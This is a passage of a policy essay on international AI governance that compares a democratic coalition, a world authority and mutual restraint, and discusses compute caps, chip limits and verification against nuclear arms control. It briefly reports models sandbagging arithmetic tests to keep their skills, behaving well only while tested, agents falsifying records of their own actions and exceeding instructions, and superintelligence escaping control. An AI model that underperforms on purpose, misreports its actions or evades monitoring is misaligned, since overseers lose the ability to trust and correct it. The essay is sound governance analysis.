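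### Dominance by one state or a coalition

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argues for a coalition of democracies. He expects AI to soon become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the main source of any nation's military and economic power. With 100 million such geniuses, a government could assign 10 million each to strategy, drone production and intelligence. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Because AI could also make repression permanent, he thinks it matters enormously that the strongest states are democracies.

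Members of Amodei's coalition would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would defend one another, coordinate the testing of dangerous models, and accept safeguards against using AI to repress their own people. Amodei wants membership to become steadily more attractive and exclusion more damaging, so that less friendly countries join once they are ready to meet the standards. Ideally, every country would eventually join.

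The proposal has advantages. It can start without China's consent, and exporters can deny chips without first inspecting Chinese laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case for racing also relies on an American lead, adds that a country far enough ahead could use some of its lead to work on safety. Amodei is also more worried about power at home than most advocates of dominance. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and he doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to either companies or governments.

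But Amodei describes a coalition of sovereign states in which each keeps full authority over its own affairs. In Deudney's terms, that leaves out the essential part, which is the other members' power to stop the strongest one. Allies might have some leverage anyway, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Amodei would have members share the chips and machines freely, which would give up that leverage.

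*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against trying to win a race to superintelligence. It accepts the assumption behind most arguments for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this would also give rivals good reason to attack the project or steal from it. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project, or thought they could win. If rivals didn't understand the stakes, they wouldn't be racing, so the leader wouldn't need to race either. A project this big is unlikely to stay hidden, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. And if rivals thought they could win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

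To overpower every army and every other AI system, the leader's own system would have to improve extremely fast, and methods of control that worked a few months earlier might no longer work. A system that could defeat foreign armies would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. If the leader did keep control, the few people directing the project would hold the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a successful coup much easier. Because the project would have developed quickly and in secret, a legislature would have had little chance to constrain it.

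Deudney wrote about superintelligence in a 2024 article with Devanshu Singh. They credit it with "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God", a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Citing the article, Katzke and Futerman doubt that any constitution could bound such a power, in which case the best citizens could hope for would be an enlightened despot. This weakens the case for dominance by a democracy, and for building a superintelligence first and dividing control of it afterwards.

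I find the prediction of war the weakest of these steps.

A government can understand what is at stake and still not dare to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, especially while the work inside looks like ordinary business. This does little to support the case for dominance, because a China too cautious to attack might also be willing to negotiate. It does weaken the case for MAIM, which depends on a believable threat of attack.

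Dominance would end a race, but it would protect other states only as long as the winner chose to. Patell and Guest explain that promises of good behaviour are hard to believe because a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation loses little by breaking its word, and its leaders may change. They add that rivals who are unsure whether dominance is possible may need much less reassurance. The coalition's lead may therefore be tolerable if it turns out to be small, but a decisive lead would leave no checks except those inside the winning states.

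### A world authority

The case for a world authority is strongest where several developers could each cause a catastrophe. The least careful developer could then harm everyone, however responsible the rest are. If ten independent projects each ran a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18 per cent. A single authority would have no competitors, so it could stop for a year to fix a safety problem without falling behind. It could also pool the research that rivals now keep secret.

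Cheaper technology strengthens the case. In *Triple Risk*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty between a few governments would then not cover many of the people it needed to bind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the same reasoning much further in his proposal for near-universal surveillance.

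Governments considered something like this in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled uranium and the most dangerous nuclear plants, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The talks failed because the United States meant to keep its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Hendrycks and colleagues see the proposed "CERN for AI", an international laboratory named after the European physics centre, as a descendant of the plan. States setting up the laboratory would also have to agree on who gives up what first.

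If governments overcame it, the authority would have to know about every large computing facility, and eventually about many small ones, while its members would have to know what the authority's staff were doing. The second task would be harder, because members would no longer have comparable laboratories or experts of their own. A faction that captured the authority would face no foreign power able to defeat it and no neighbouring country where its opponents could regroup. If machines did the policing, a revolt might not succeed either, because the authority, unlike Locke's commander of 100,000 men, would not need men to enforce its orders. A technical mistake would also be harder to catch without a second project to find it, and a misaligned system might rule through the authority or instead of it.

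How serious this danger is depends on what AI can do. If advanced AI gives no decisive advantage, the authority is a large laboratory with a legal monopoly, and its members' armies could close it. If AI does give a decisive advantage, those armies could not close the authority, but this is also the case in which a monopoly looks most necessary. Designers might reduce the danger by placing the authority's data centres in rival countries and letting each major member shut down the whole operation. These sensible precautions would turn the authority into a system of mutual restraint.

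### What mutual restraint offers and costs

Under mutual restraint, no state has to trust the winner of an AI race. Each keeps enough capability to resume its own work if the agreement fails, and gets some means of stopping the others from going too far. Katzke and Futerman argue that states could accept this out of self-interest, because an AI race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other will race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by cheating whatever the other does.

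A state's choice depends heavily on how much it values racing while the other side holds back, as some invented numbers show. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race 1, and holding back while the other races 0. If racing alone is worth 4, restraint is the better choice for a state that puts the chance of the other side's restraint above one in seven. If racing alone is worth 9, that chance must be above 50 per cent. If it is worth 11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice however confident the state is. Katzke and Futerman think war, loss of control and despotism make racing alone worth very little. A president who believes that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Donald Trump has put it, will value it far more highly.

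Even a state that fears superintelligence may race to build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. That government will go ahead if it thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be no better than losing control of its own. It would decide against building if anything brought the chance of China doing so below 10 per cent, which even imperfect inspections could do.

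The biggest drawback of mutual restraint is that it requires good monitoring. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, find that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence could manage this, because such a project would be separate from civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. That is optimistic, because the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell AI to everyone else, and an inspector in their data centres might see commercial and military work along with the research.

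Mutual restraint is also slow. Members with vetoes can delay a necessary response as easily as a reckless project, and delay matters when an attack can be over within days, as the one on Hugging Face was in July 2026. The parties would therefore have to leave some emergency power undivided, as the American framers did with their army, and accept the risk of abuse. Restraint also invites free riding, because a state outside the agreement benefits from the safety it creates and can use the pause to catch up. There will be more such states as the technology spreads.

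Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt that gave them no way to detect and stop violations. This is a fair criticism of a bare promise, but a weaker one of mutual restraint, which includes powers to stop a violator. Those powers could even include the threat of sabotage. Mutual restraint would still differ from MAIM because the parties would agree beforehand on the limit, the evidence needed to show a breach, and the response. MAIM's defenders want to move in that direction, and Delaney thinks their arrangement would need sound verification to last.

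Mutual restraint can be abused too. A member could use inspections to spy, or delay a rival's harmless research with repeated complaints. If the agreement collapsed, the parties would be back in a race, perhaps with less warning than before because they had relaxed. That would be dangerous, but they could try again as long as nobody had secretly gained a decisive lead, whereas they might not get a second chance if a world authority turned against them.

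### When a rival would be the better choice

Sabotage is a better choice than mutual restraint in an emergency. If a rival is close to automating its AI research, refuses to talk, and still depends on a few exposed data centres, a limited attack may be the only way to gain time. The case for sabotage weakens as projects become better protected, because the attacks that would still work are also the most likely to start a war.

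A dominant coalition makes sense if the excluded states can't be brought into any agreement that outsiders could verify, and if the coalition's lead is large enough to let it slow down for safety. It would also need internal checks strong enough to stop its leading member, because without them it might produce the despotism it was meant to prevent. Someone who thinks a future shared with an authoritarian power would be nearly as bad as one ruled by it will accept more risk to establish such a coalition.

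A world authority would be preferable to mutual restraint only if a catastrophic system became so cheap to build that one state outside an agreement, or one careless group, could ruin everyone, and if no defence or narrower control could prevent it. Even then, the authority's founders would have to expect its monopoly to remain safer than the danger it removed, even after they had all left office.

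For now, the most advanced projects need large data centres, and no state has an insurmountable lead. Those conditions favour mutual restraint, but they may not last. Governments can prepare for sabotage or form alliances while they negotiate, provided they don't frighten the other side into giving up on an agreement.

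## Deciding what the parties agree not to do

States that choose mutual restraint still have to agree on what to restrain. Banning only superintelligence would not be enough, because the other parties might learn of a violation too late to stop it. The states have to limit something that comes earlier. The candidates are the compute used in training, the chips each side holds, the use of AI to do AI research, dangerous abilities that models show in tests, and particular uses such as attacks on nuclear command.

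*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's technical governance team, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Other states would join as parties. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

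Every party would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

### Compute used in training

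Under the draft, nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 must report it first, open the code and data to inspection, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The coalition's technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24.

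These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A compute cap blocks large models without anyone having to determine whether they are dangerous, so it also blocks harmless ones. The United States would give up its lead, though people could keep using existing models.

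A developer could stay under the cap and still defeat its purpose by getting more capability out of each operation. It might also divide one long run into several and call them separate, or train a general system under a medical exemption. The draft guards against one trick, using less precise arithmetic, by counting operations in two ways and applying the higher figure.

### How a compute limit decays

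Better algorithms are the largest problem for any fixed cap. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run that needs C operations today would need C/6^t after t years to produce an equally capable model. MIRI's draft relies on an older estimate of threefold a year.

The table applies both rates to a run that needs 10^26 operations today. Its last two columns show how far the draft's limits would have to fall, at the sixfold rate, to keep excluding the same capabilities.

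| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold rate | Operations needed, threefold rate | Training cap needed | Chip limit needed (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

At the sixfold rate, a run that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under the draft's cap of 10^24 in about two years and seven months, and at the threefold rate in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

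In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that frontier models already need less compute than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone misses capable models and that reliance on it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese). Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead, but at the sixfold rate, a tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

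*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models, which could undermine agreements based on compute. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the disclosure covers most Claude models but not necessarily the largest, and that Claude Fable 5.0 may have needed about 3 × 10^26 operations. If newer methods cut that by two thirds, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it, a hundred times MIRI's cap. The disclosure therefore weakens laws that start at 10^26 operations much more than it weakens the draft, though it also shortens the time for which the draft's numbers would work.

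### Chips

Chips are harder to improve in secret than algorithms. Under the draft, owners of any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to move it to a declared facility within 120 days. Private owners could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely. The limit follows from the training thresholds, because 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in working order at the end of 2025, so states would be looking for sets as small as a millionth of the total.

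A chip limit slows secret training. It can also reduce the danger that a party will withdraw from the agreement and quickly overtake the others, since the council could cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling. The limit would burden every university and small company with a modest cluster, as well as armed forces that don't want inspectors near their computers.

Someone determined to evade the limit would scatter the chips. A thousand H100s in sixty-odd separate sets could perform 10^24 operations in about twelve days, if they could work together as efficiently as a single cluster. Slow connections currently make that difficult. The draft counts chips networked to do a job together as one cluster and bans research into training across scattered sites, but a few researchers doing this work would be much harder to find than a data centre.

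A party could also use its declared chips, without moving them, to run permitted models that search for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues considered this a minor danger in August 2025, when existing models did not seem able to contribute much to superintelligence. The danger is greater now that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

### Automated AI research

MIRI's draft deals with this by restricting the research, whoever or whatever does it. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, better AI chips, and better ways of making them. Parties may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate science or robots for specific tasks, is still allowed as long as it does not advance general abilities.

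This ban does more than any other limit in the draft to keep the compute cap effective for longer, and it also intrudes the most on ordinary scientific life. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it but can't see how the agreement would survive without it. The exemption for applications is the obvious way around the ban. A laboratory could legally develop a more efficient training method for a drug-discovery model and later apply it to a general one.

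*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, has a much narrower aim. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It sets no threshold and bans no research. The signatories want to be able to slow down later, whereas MIRI wants to stop now. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI text, recommends against smaller steps that only keep the option open, because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late.

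The statement leaves a lot to work out. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. IFP, an American think tank, suggests identifying the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and compute into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. This would sacrifice less than a ban would, and IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today. But governments would have to decide, under pressure, whether a company had reached a threshold.

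The United States and China are unlikely to agree on a number for how much AI is speeding up research, since even METR, a friendly examiner with unusually good access to Anthropic, couldn't measure the speed-up there with confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

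Compute is easier to count. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to cap the share of compute that each company uses to make AI more capable. In their example, a company that now uses 64 per cent for this would have to shift most of that compute to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

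A company could relabel capabilities research as safety work, because the two often use the same experiments. It could also buy more chips. If it had 4.3 times as many, 15 per cent of the new total would equal the 64 per cent it used before. A cap on the share used for capabilities research therefore needs a cap on the total as well.

### Dangerous capabilities shown in tests

A limit on capabilities would fit the danger most closely. Parties might agree not to keep or release a model that could design a pandemic virus or escape its operators' control, but still allow large, harmless models. But a dangerous model already exists by the time anyone tests it, so someone could steal it, or it could act on its own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which passing a compute threshold triggers audits of the model, its security and its developer's management, and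 possibly a pause.

The tests may also be poor. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in early 2025 that evaluations were not on track to fill the role that such commitments gave them. A developer also has many ways to pass the tests, such as training a model to do badly on the expected questions, withholding the tools that would make the model dangerous, or testing a weaker version.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a simpler measurement, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but show how easily a company could game it. A very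 capable model would have infinite loss if it never produced the letter Z. Auditors would notice that, but might miss subtler versions.

Loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) accepts loss as a research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the supporting figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. A cap on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

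Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. This combination is harder to game, but a developer can still easily make a model look weaker than it is, so a clean result from a distrusted rival is weak evidence. Making a model look stronger than it is is difficult, so a test that reveals a dangerous ability is good evidence. Parties should therefore use test results only to tighten limits.

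### Particular uses

States could also forbid certain acts without restricting the technology. The most valuable promise of this kind would be never to use AI to break into another state's nuclear command and warning systems, on which retaliation depends. No laboratory would have to close or admit inspectors, and only a state that wanted the option of a disarming strike would give up much. Better algorithms would not weaken the ban, because it would cover the act regardless of the model's size.

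In SALT I and several later arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly promised not to interfere with the satellites and sensors that each used to check on the other. Scher and colleagues copy this promise into their draft.

A state could get around a ban on attacks by entering a rival's command network, calling it espionage, and keeping the access for a later war. The ban should therefore cover any entry, though intelligence agencies would resist that. A state might also blame an attack on a private group, or on an AI agent that had exceeded its instructions, as OpenAI's did in July. Each party would therefore need to accept responsibility for agents run from its territory. Even then, the ban would not address pathogens, and it would stop an uncontrolled AI system only if the system's operators were able to stop it.

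### Limits for parties that distrust each other

Rivals should base an agreement on things they can count. Chips are the best foundation, because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and a cap on training compute adds a clear rule about their use. Neither limit will last without some limit on research. Combining the chip limit with a cap on the compute each side uses for capabilities research is a better start than banning ideas, which would keep giving suspicious parties grounds to accuse each other. The cap slows the search for better algorithms without requiring anyone to police what researchers think about. The promise about nuclear command can come first, since the parties give up little by making it and it doesn't depend on the rest.

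The rules for changing the limits matter as much as the limits themselves. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change the thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 14 per cent in those thirty days. If the council is deadlocked, the old limit stays in force and permits more capable AI every month, so a party that wants a looser limit can get one by withholding its approval.

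Reversing the default would be safer. The training cap and the chip limit would fall on a schedule unless both powers agreed to hold them, and any increase would also need both to agree. Either power could then block a loosening on its own, which is the kind of check republican theory requires. A state that was behind might abuse this power to hold back the leader, so the schedule should be based on evidence. Each year the technical body could retrain a reference model with the best methods it knew and measure how much less compute the training needed. Since each side may be hiding better methods, the limits should fall by somewhat more than the measured reduction.

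Even a good schedule can't lower the chip limit indefinitely. At the sixfold rate, the limit would have to fall below a single H100 in about nineteen months, and the parties would soon be trying to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. The treaty should set a minimum chip limit in advance and require the parties to negotiate a replacement well before they reach it.

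## What can be observed about AI and about nuclear arsenals

A cap on chips or training compute will reassure a rival only if the rival can see that the cap holds. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the example of Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996. The United States still invaded in 2003, largely to end those programmes. American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence that the programmes still existed, but Iraq had hidden such work before, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. A government that can't see whether its rival is holding back has to plan as if the rival isn't, which gives the rival less reason to hold back.

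### What nuclear verification could count

Nuclear arms control has mostly limited large objects that take years to build. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the warhead total included every warhead on a deployed missile but only one for each bomber, however many the bomber could carry.

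Under New START, each side could inspect the other 18 times a year. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) lists ten visits to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes how inspectors at a missile base picked one missile and counted its warheads. The warheads could stay covered, so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

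Ten random picks a year are enough to catch large-scale cheating, even among hundreds of missiles. If a state had overloaded a quarter of its missiles, ten picks would find at least one about 94 per cent of the time. If it had overloaded one in forty, the chance would be only 22 per cent, but so few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between such large arsenals. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces every six months and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They shared flight data from up to five missile launches a year, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

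Inspectors can also measure the material that bombs are made from. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the operator's records, and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of bomb-ready material within about a month. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and some experts think the thresholds are too high.

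Test explosions can be detected from much further away because they shake the ground. Seismometers in many countries detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although it was smaller than a kiloton. Very small explosions are harder to detect, which makes it easier to dispute whether they happened. Chinese and American officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss US allegations that China had resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

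Verification never covered stored warheads well. They are small and look much like other objects in a bunker, and New START did not limit them. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each, so the treaty's limit covered less than a third of either stockpile. This gap was tolerable because a stored warhead can't reach another country until somebody loads it onto a missile or bomber, and missiles and bombers were easier to watch.

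New START's counting no longer takes place. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and in September 2025 it offered to respect the central limits for one year after the treaty's end, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In November, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no limits, and no negotiations on limits have begun.

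### What an outsider can see of AI

AI chips are more like fissile material than missiles. A few large factories make them, but afterwards they are easy to move and hide. A server with eight Nvidia H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. Two such servers would fit in a van, and they hold as many chips as MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a declared facility. Chips are also far more common than plutonium. Hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry wants plutonium, but universities, banks and hospitals all have uses for AI chips, so millions of chips would already be scattered around the world when a treaty began.

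Large data centres are easier to find, partly because of the electricity they use. A site with 300,000 H100s would draw roughly 400 megawatts. But a training run of 10^26 operations would need only about 30,000 H100s for 100 days, if they ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Those H100s would draw about 40 megawatts before cooling, no more than some data centres built for other purposes draw. The two servers in the van would need about 20 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for an electric car.

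Locating a data centre does not show what it is used for. Its owner can use it to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, while also analysing satellite images for an army. Nuclear plants can also serve both civil and military purposes, but a state that wants a bomb must at some point divert material, and inspectors can notice that some is missing. A data centre's owner can change what the chips are doing without removing any material, so inspectors have no such loss to detect.

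Model weights are even harder to track. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch a state destroy a missile under a treaty and know that the missile is gone, but a state that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can list everyone who has them.

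Algorithms may leave no visible trace outside the company that uses them. A bomb design is just as easy to hide, but it is useless without fissile material, and even a very good design needs several kilograms. Better algorithms reduce the need for compute much more than better bomb designs reduce the need for fissile material. If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen as fast as the compute needed for a given AI capability, about sixfold a year, the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms would have fallen to about 4 kilograms after one year and 700 grams after two.

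### What capability tests can prove

Other countries can detect evidence of a nuclear test without the tester's help, but a test of an AI model happens inside a computer, and outsiders learn only what the developer tells them or lets them try for themselves. Even with full access, an examiner can establish only the minimum a model is capable of, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or different tools. A model that passes as harmless could also become dangerous later because somebody has connected it to new software.

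The model itself may also distort the result. Nuclear inspectors have to worry about dishonest governments, but not about deception by the missiles themselves. In 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research gave several models documents stating that a high score on an arithmetic test would lead their developers to remove their arithmetic skill. Some of them, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately did worse. A model that recognises a test can also behave well until the test ends, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their own actions.

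Examiners could reduce these problems by studying a model for months, retraining it to bring out hidden abilities, or inspecting its internal workings. To allow this for its best model, a rival would have to give foreign examiners something close to the weights. The examiners might learn how to copy the model or make it fail, so the developer's government would have good reason to refuse.

### When inspectors learn too much

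Coe and Vaynman think this kind of refusal explains why arms control is so rare. States could save a lot of money by limiting their arms, and they could settle fears of cheating by inviting inspectors in. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

They model this as a game between a state that might arm secretly and one that watches it. Cheating costs k and has a probability λ of producing the new weapon before the watching state can respond. The weapon would be worth G to the cheater, compared with the punishment for cheating. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The deal saves the two sides a total of S, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. A successful weapon also reveals the cheating, so the chance of losing the reward is λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving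 out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

A small rise in the chance that cheating succeeds quickly can greatly increase the detection rate needed. Take some invented numbers, with S at 10, G at 60 and k at 1. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of quick success, the watching state must detect at least 44 per cent of failed attempts. If that chance rises to 15 per cent and nothing else changes, it must detect about 76 per cent. Automated AI research could raise the requirement by making it more likely that a cheater reaches its goal before anyone notices.

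More monitoring deters cheating, but it also gives the watching state information that would help it in a war or an arms race. With enough information, that state would rather exploit it than keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, even over a decisive weapon. So AI's power alone would not rule out an agreement to control it. But the model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, and false alarms could be common with AI because permitted and forbidden work look so similar.

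The historical cases fit the argument well. Saddam Hussein resisted inspections of his palaces because he lived in them, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to make contact with people plotting against him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, and the British government feared that inspectors would discover how little ammunition and equipment it had.

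The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can get around the problem. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They settled for less access and designed a sensor for a missile factory's exit. The sensor could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

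The theory explains less about why agreements end. Most deals between rivals need good monitoring, but good monitoring doesn't make leaders want a deal. New START lapsed although both sides knew how to verify it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals have to be open to a deal before it is useful to discuss enforcement, and that they do not seem to be. Vaynman's later book looks at politics inside states and, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, finds that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make agreements possible.

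The conflict between transparency and security looks fairly mild for chips. Counting chips would show how much computing power a state has and where it is, but rivals can already see the largest data centres from space. The exception is chips that armed forces keep at secret sites.

Training runs are more sensitive. To confirm that a run stays below a cap and uses only permitted methods, inspectors might need to see code and data, and a state could use what they learned to improve its own models. A device similar to the factory sensor that reported only how much training had taken place would make a deal much easier. Deployed models are the most sensitive, because inspectors checking how an army uses AI would learn about its plans, its targets and the mistakes its systems make.

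### When civil and military uses look the same

Some technologies are easier to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to whether observers can tell military from civil uses and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors need a closer look, which exposes more secrets if the technology is widely used. They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons.

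Long-range missiles moved into the easiest group around 1970. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans demanded inspections and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the Americans dropped the demand. Warships have always been easy to tell from merchant ships. Shipbuilding is closely connected to the rest of a navy and the economy, but spies could do the checking without entering a shipyard.

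Nuclear plants are hard to classify from outside because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they are isolated from most other military and economic activity, so states could let inspectors in without exposing their armies. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about the rest of their defences.

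The hardest technologies to control are both widely used and hard to classify as civilian or military. Vaynman and Volpe call this category the "dead zone" of arms control and say it includes cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and, since 1970, space technology. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such doubts, but the Americans feared exposing their most sensitive satellites. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and it has no effective verification.

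Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up there too. In their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, they reject an "IAEA for AI" because inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring watermarks or separate hardware. They accept that this could work only if a secret lead would be brief and give only a limited advantage.

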